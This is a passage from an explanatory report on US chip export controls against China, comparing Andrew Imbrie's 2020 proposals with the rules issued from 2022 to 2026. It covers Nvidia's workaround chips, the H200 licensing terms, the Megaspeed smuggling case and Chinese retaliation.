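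Suppose TSMC makes a $200 chip for Huawei and $30 of that value is controlled American content. The American share is 15 percent, so TSMC can ship the chip without a licence under the 25 percent rule but needs one under a 10 percent rule. If the American content is worth $18, the share is 9 percent and TSMC needs no licence under either rule.

These percentages match those reported at the time. The fan site Huawei Update put American content at 15 percent for TSMC's 14-nanometre chips and 9 percent for its 7-nanometre chips. Asia Times cited an internal TSMC assessment consistent with those figures. If the figures were right, the lower threshold would have covered Huawei's older chips but not its best ones.

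The threshold was poorly suited to the chokepoint Khan had identified, because a chip can contain little American technology by value and still be impossible to make without American machines. Measuring the percentage is also difficult and potentially arbitrary, according to Clarke in *TSMC says not fazed by lowering of 'dual-use' threshold*, though TSMC told analysts it would comply with whatever rule applied.

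The Pentagon objected that the draft would harm American technology companies, the same concern that had led Imbrie and his co-authors to urge restraint. The White House economic adviser Larry Kudlow also said the administration did not want to "put our great companies out of business". The Pentagon later reportedly dropped its objection. But the rule that ended TSMC's sales to Huawei in May 2020 relied on the American technology used in production, which let Washington restrict the 7-nanometre chips as well.

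### Choosing a few technologies to protect

Imbrie made chips part of a broader strategy in a 2020 paper for the German Marshall Fund's Alliance for Securing Democracy. He drew on Andrew Marshall, an American defence strategist who had advised the US Air Force in 1972 to match American strengths against Soviet weaknesses. Imbrie applied this advice to China and recommended that democracies increase their advantage in five areas: hardware, data, talent, innovation and rule-setting. For hardware, this meant exploiting the same chokepoints as before. He thought alliances were the best place to start, since by his count the United States had security guarantees with 52 countries and China with one, North Korea.

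China's difficulty with chipmaking equipment suits this approach because money alone can't solve it quickly. But pressure also gives a rival a reason to work on its weaknesses. Marshall's logic helps a government decide where to apply pressure more than how much to apply, a question Imbrie took up in another paper that spring.

Imbrie and Fedasiuk (2020), in *Untangling the Web*, wrote that the United States and its allies should "wield a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". They did not want to restrict China's access to all technologies, and they proposed three guidelines for choosing which to protect:

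- **Risk:** how much allied companies stand to lose if the technology leaks, and whether China could use it for censorship or surveillance. Machine learning algorithms had already spread widely, but the barriers to making chips were still high.
- **Resilience:** whether allied companies could withstand Chinese retaliation. Some technologies deserved protection even at that price.
- **Rules of the road:** whether allies could agree on where research should stay open and where it should not.

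Imbrie and Fedasiuk gave chipmaking equipment as their example of a technology worth protecting. It does well on the first guideline, but the second is harder to satisfy for companies that earn 15 to 30 percent of their revenue in China. They did not say how to weigh the guidelines against one another, so two governments could apply all three and reach different decisions.

Most of their paper concerns the movement of people and money. They found that 65 percent of China's technology-related investment abroad since 2014, or $36.7 billion, had gone to countries other than the United States. Only a third of the doctoral and postdoctoral researchers who won one Chinese government scholarship were studying in the United States. American restrictions alone would therefore not affect most of this investment or most of these researchers. The movement of people matters for chips because, if Khan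 was right that know-how is China's main bottleneck, an experienced engineer may be worth more to a Chinese toolmaker than another imported machine.

Cooperation could also hurt American companies. Imbrie and Fedasiuk noted that Japan was considering limits on foreign investments as small as 1 percent of a company. They wanted Washington to negotiate with its allies so that the allies' new screening rules would not accidentally shut out American investors.

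### Taiwan as asset and exposure

Any agreement on finished chips depends above all on Taiwan. The 2020 figures already showed its importance, and TSMC still made roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips in 2026. AmCham Taiwan's *All Eyes on the Global Semiconductor Industry* (2023) says the company provides more than a third of the new computing power the world gains each year. TSMC is a very effective point of control because buyers it refuses to supply have few other sources.

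The same concentration also makes the United States vulnerable. Taiwan is less than 100 miles from China, which claims the island and keeps it under constant military pressure. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei in 2022, Beijing responded with six live-fire exercises around the island, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle*. A blockade or war that stopped TSMC's factories would cut off the supply of chips to Nvidia, Google and TSMC's other customers. American companies might suffer most, since they own most of the world's AI compute and have the largest plans to expand it.

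The terms of sale could affect this danger. As long as Chinese companies buy from TSMC, China also loses if TSMC's factories stop. The 2020 plan would have preserved some of this shared interest in keeping them running, while a complete ban would remove it. That interest may not influence Beijing much, since its claim to Taiwan is far older than the island's chip industry.

The other way to reduce the exposure is to build factories elsewhere. In January 2020 Imbrie and colleagues thought that bringing chip manufacturing back to the United States would be difficult but not impossible. TSMC's $165 billion American expansion is under way, but its working Arizona fab is a generation behind the 3-nanometre process that Nvidia's Vera Rubin needs. It therefore can't replace Taiwan for the newest AI processors, and the most advanced production will probably remain concentrated in Taiwan for the rest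 of the decade.

Washington has used pressure as well as persuasion to get these factories. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. government plans tariff exemptions for TSMC* reports that the Trump administration planned to exempt American companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon from new chip tariffs, and that the number of exempt TSMC chips might depend on how much TSMC invests in the United States. This may speed up construction, but it also uses Taiwan's access to the American market as leverage, while Imbrie's plan depended on Taiwan's willing cooperation.

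## How closely do US chip export rules since 2022 follow his proposals, and have they worked?

The rules resemble Imbrie's proposals on chipmaking equipment but not on finished chips. In 2020 he and his co-authors wanted to restrict the equipment but sell China the chips, so that it would stay dependent on imports. The Biden administration restricted both. The Trump administration later reopened some chip sales, but by then Beijing was limiting imports. The controls have helped keep Chinese chip production small, but they have done less to hold back Chinese AI models.

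### Chips and equipment, 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for advanced chip factories. The bureau had previously acted mainly against individual companies such as Huawei, but the new rule covered the whole country. It blocked sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and of American tools for factories making logic chips at about 16 nanometres or below, the range that Khan had said leading AI chips required.

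Nvidia soon found a way around the chip limits. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded thresholds for both calculating speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia cut the data exchange rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the slower versions to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800.

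In October 2023 the bureau closed this gap with a score called total processing performance, which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. A second measure, performance density, accounts for the chip's size. The 2023 revision also required licences for AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly than the H100 but has fast memory that suits inference.

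The United States imposed its controls alone in October 2022, then negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan. Japan's controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment took effect in July 2023, and Dutch controls on ASML's more advanced immersion machines followed in September.

In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory, equipment for advanced packaging and more chipmaking tools to the restrictions. It also put 140 more Chinese organisations on the Entity List. The memory controls use a chokepoint that was not in the 2020 plan.

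### How the foreign direct product rule works

Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can need an American export licence even if it contains no American parts. The rule applies to items made with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment is based on them, but only if the items are going to a listed buyer or to a country or use that the rule covers.

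For example, if a Chinese firm orders an AI chip from TSMC, the first condition is met because TSMC's factory uses American deposition tools. Selling the chip to a Chinese firm meets the second condition if the chip's performance is above the limit, and TSMC then needs a licence. Unlike under the 25 percent threshold, the share of American content in the chip's value doesn't matter.

The bureau used this rule against Huawei in 2020, applied versions of it to advanced computing in 2022, and extended it to more foreign-made equipment in 2024. The 2024 extension exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. This gave allies a reason to cooperate, but it also showed them that Washington could restrict their companies' sales if they didn't.

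### The reversals of 2025

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set licensing requirements for AI chips worldwide. It exempted the United States and 18 partners. Most other countries could buy chips up to a national limit, or through approved data centres. The bureau would normally refuse licences for China, Russia and North Korea. Four of the six "optimal partners" in *Agile Alliances* were exempt (Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands), but Israel and Singapore were not.

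The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. According to Quartz (2026), this may have let Chinese AI companies buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licences. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance that sales to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad had needed a licence all along, because that requirement was older than the diffusion rule.

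The administration first required a licence to sell the H20 to China, then months later, in August 2025, approved sales on condition that the US government received 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted that this condition might conflict with the Constitution's ban on export taxes and with a federal law that bars the bureau from charging fees for export licences. Beijing raised security concerns about the chip soon after the approval.

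Washington also began to trade controls for Chinese concessions. It had told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, but dropped the requirement in July 2025 after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused a rule that extended restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. The pause was due to end on November 9, 2026, unless the bureau extended it.

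### H200 sales and the November 2026 rule

In January 2026 the bureau began to consider applications to sell the older H200 to China case by case, under conditions published in the Federal Register (2026). Shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. Production for China must not take factory capacity away from American orders. The Chinese buyer must screen remote users, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment in the United States before export.

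TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, and Washington collects a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China. Taxing them as imports probably avoids the constitutional problem with the H20 deal.

Companies asked to sell China far more chips than it received. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed requests for 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips and approvals for more than 879,000. But the approved licences were marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

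The main obstacle was the Chinese government. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

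The bureau's next rule, which took effect on November 19, dealt mainly with rented computing power. A seller now needs a licence to supply a foreign data centre that would give a substantial amount of it to companies from China or other countries under US arms embargoes. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million points of total processing performance per data centre or linked group of data centres. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A Chinese company could still rent enough to run modest services, but not to train a leading model at one site.

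The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days to obtain licences.

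In early December 2026, Nvidia could still apply to sell H200s to China but was not shipping any. Congress was considering writing the restrictions on Nvidia's Blackwell chips into law.

### How do the rules compare with the 2020 plan?

The equipment controls follow Imbrie's proposals most closely. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan now restrict exports of lithography, deposition and etching machines, as he and his colleagues proposed. But the limits are looser than Khan wanted. The governments concentrated on newer machines and advanced factories, so Chinese firms could still make near-frontier AI chips with older immersion machines.

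The 2022 and 2023 chip rules went against the 2020 plan by withholding the best AI chips from China, though they did not ban every AI chip. The H200 terms are closer to the plan, since they let China buy an older chip in limited numbers. But under the plan, Washington would have agreed the terms of sale with Taiwan and South Korea. It negotiated the H200 terms with Beijing instead.

Washington has a mixed record on consulting allies. It published the 2022 controls before it had a deal with the Dutch and Japanese, so American toolmakers faced restrictions first, while their foreign rivals could keep selling. In September 2025 it decided to withdraw a general authorisation that had let Samsung and SK Hynix send American tools to their plants in China. It issued the November 2026 rule without advance notice or public comment, although it affected Singapore, another of the six partners.

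The State Department also tried a more cooperative approach in December 2025, when it launched Pax Silica, an initiative with allies including Japan and South Korea to secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. Pax Silica resembles the small group of chip-producing countries that the 2020 plan needed, but it is mainly about investment and secure supply, and does not commit its members to a shared list of export controls.

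The 2022 rule was fairly restrained for a measure that covered a whole country, since it left most older chips and many tools unrestricted. By the end of 2024 the controls also covered memory, packaging and some tools that factories use for both old and new chips. Since 2025 Washington has expanded some restrictions and suspended others, often as part of trade talks. Controls that change every few months may discourage Chinese companies from relying on American suppliers as much as permanent controls would.

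### Did Imbrie influence the rules?

Two of Imbrie's co-authors were in a position to influence the October 2022 controls. Tarun Chhabra, who co-wrote *Agile Alliances*, was senior director for technology and national security on President Biden's National Security Council staff at the time. Buchanan also worked at the White House then and later became its special adviser on AI. Imbrie himself was a diplomat, while the Commerce Department issues export rules.

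These careers show that people who shared some of his ideas had access to decision-makers, but not that his papers shaped a rule. The equipment strategy was older than his papers, since the Dutch government had already held up ASML's first EUV shipment to China in 2019 under American pressure. If officials had followed *Agile Alliances* closely, they would probably not have cut off advanced chips in the same rule as the equipment.

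Imbrie seems to have since become more open to controls on chips themselves. In a 2025 paper, he and Schiestle suggested that the shift to inference might strengthen the case for them.

### Chinese production and smuggling

China still makes few AI chips. Huawei's output is only a few percent of Nvidia's, and Chinese developers use Chinese chips mainly for inference. The controls on chipmaking equipment and memory are a plausible cause of both the low output and the limited use, although Huawei would have found it hard to catch up with Nvidia anyway.

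Production would probably be lower still if enforcement had been better. The Congressional Research Service points out that a listing covers only named companies and subsidiaries. Some experts say Huawei made its Ascend AI chips at factories that the bureau knew about but had not listed. Until December 2024, AMEC, a leading Chinese toolmaker, kept a special authorisation to import certain American goods without individual licences. Chinese companies also had time to stockpile machines before restrictions took effect.

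Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese companies obtained through smuggling and front companies. The largest known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly arranged $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023. This was three weeks after Washington restricted sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide, and four days after a new Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed.

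Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. Yet it won a commitment from Alibaba, borrowed heavily and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers shipped them without a licence because the company was nominally Singaporean. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other firms that had bought Nvidia chips reportedly kept supplying it.

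Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee on December 3 that the company's chips had probably been smuggled, the Associated Press reported in *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia's chips have been improperly diverted* (2026). He said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting them, and he gave no total. The Justice Department has not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing.

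McGuire calls the case, at a minimum, a massive compliance failure. It also shows a weakness in relying on sellers to check their customers, because sellers earn money from the sale and may never see who uses the chips.

### Lost sales and Chinese retaliation

Nvidia has borne the most visible cost. When the government required a licence for the H20 in 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. Its latest sales forecast assumes no sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's generation. But Nvidia and other chip firms can't make enough chips to meet American demand, so Nvidia can often sell elsewhere what it doesn't sell in China. Makers of chipmaking equipment are more exposed because they depend heavily on Chinese customers.

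China has retaliated with its own export controls on gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, which manufacturers elsewhere struggle to replace. The magnet controls gave Beijing enough leverage to win the 2025 concession on chip-design software, which had looked like a strong American chokepoint.

Beijing has also used competition law. Under terms it imposed in 2020, Nvidia must let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs. In September 2025 the Chinese market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken those terms. An American company that obeys one government's rules can therefore risk penalties from the other.

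### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Huang lobbied for months to reopen H200 sales. Those who agree with him argue that controls give Huawei and other Chinese suppliers a protected market, while sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Imbrie and his colleagues made a similar argument in 2020.

The best evidence for this view is that Beijing turned down chips its companies wanted. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) argued in August that the first deliveries had come too late for Nvidia because domestic chips were already taking over the market. Chinese toolmakers' recent gains also support this view.

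Supporters of controls reply that China was pursuing self-reliance long before 2022. In 2014 its government set the goal of a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, and it has often restricted foreign firms once Chinese ones could replace them. If American controls were the main cause of China's push for self-reliance, relaxing them should have increased Chinese imports substantially. Instead, Beijing kept most of the H200s out. This is limited evidence, however, because three years of restrictions may already have convinced Chinese leaders that American supply was unreliable.

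Supporters of tighter rules also point to how much computing power the chips could have added. Epoch AI's ownership estimates imply that Chinese companies had computing power equal to roughly a million H100s at the end of 2025. An H200 calculates at about the same speed as an H100, so if most of the 879,000 approved chips were H200s, delivering them all could have nearly doubled that total.

Opponents can answer that a large gap in chips has produced only a small gap in AI. In November, a group of senators cited estimates that China's best systems were six to nine months behind. Supporters would say that smuggled and rented chips help explain the small gap, and that better enforcement is the remedy. They could both be partly right, but no one can observe how far Chinese AI would have advanced without the controls, so the evidence that the rules have limited Chinese computing power is stronger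 than the evidence that they have slowed Chinese models.

Congress now seems likely to tighten the rules. McGuire expects it to pass three measures by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would ban exports of all ASML's immersion lithography machines to China. The third would require location trackers on some chips. One advocate of the measures was less sure, telling Marketplace there was up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple would pass (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

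The MATCH Act would bring American policy close to what Khan recommended in 2019. But ASML is a Dutch company, so the US government would have to persuade the Netherlands to cooperate or use American law to force ASML to comply. Persuasion would be closer to Imbrie's approach and probably easier to sustain.
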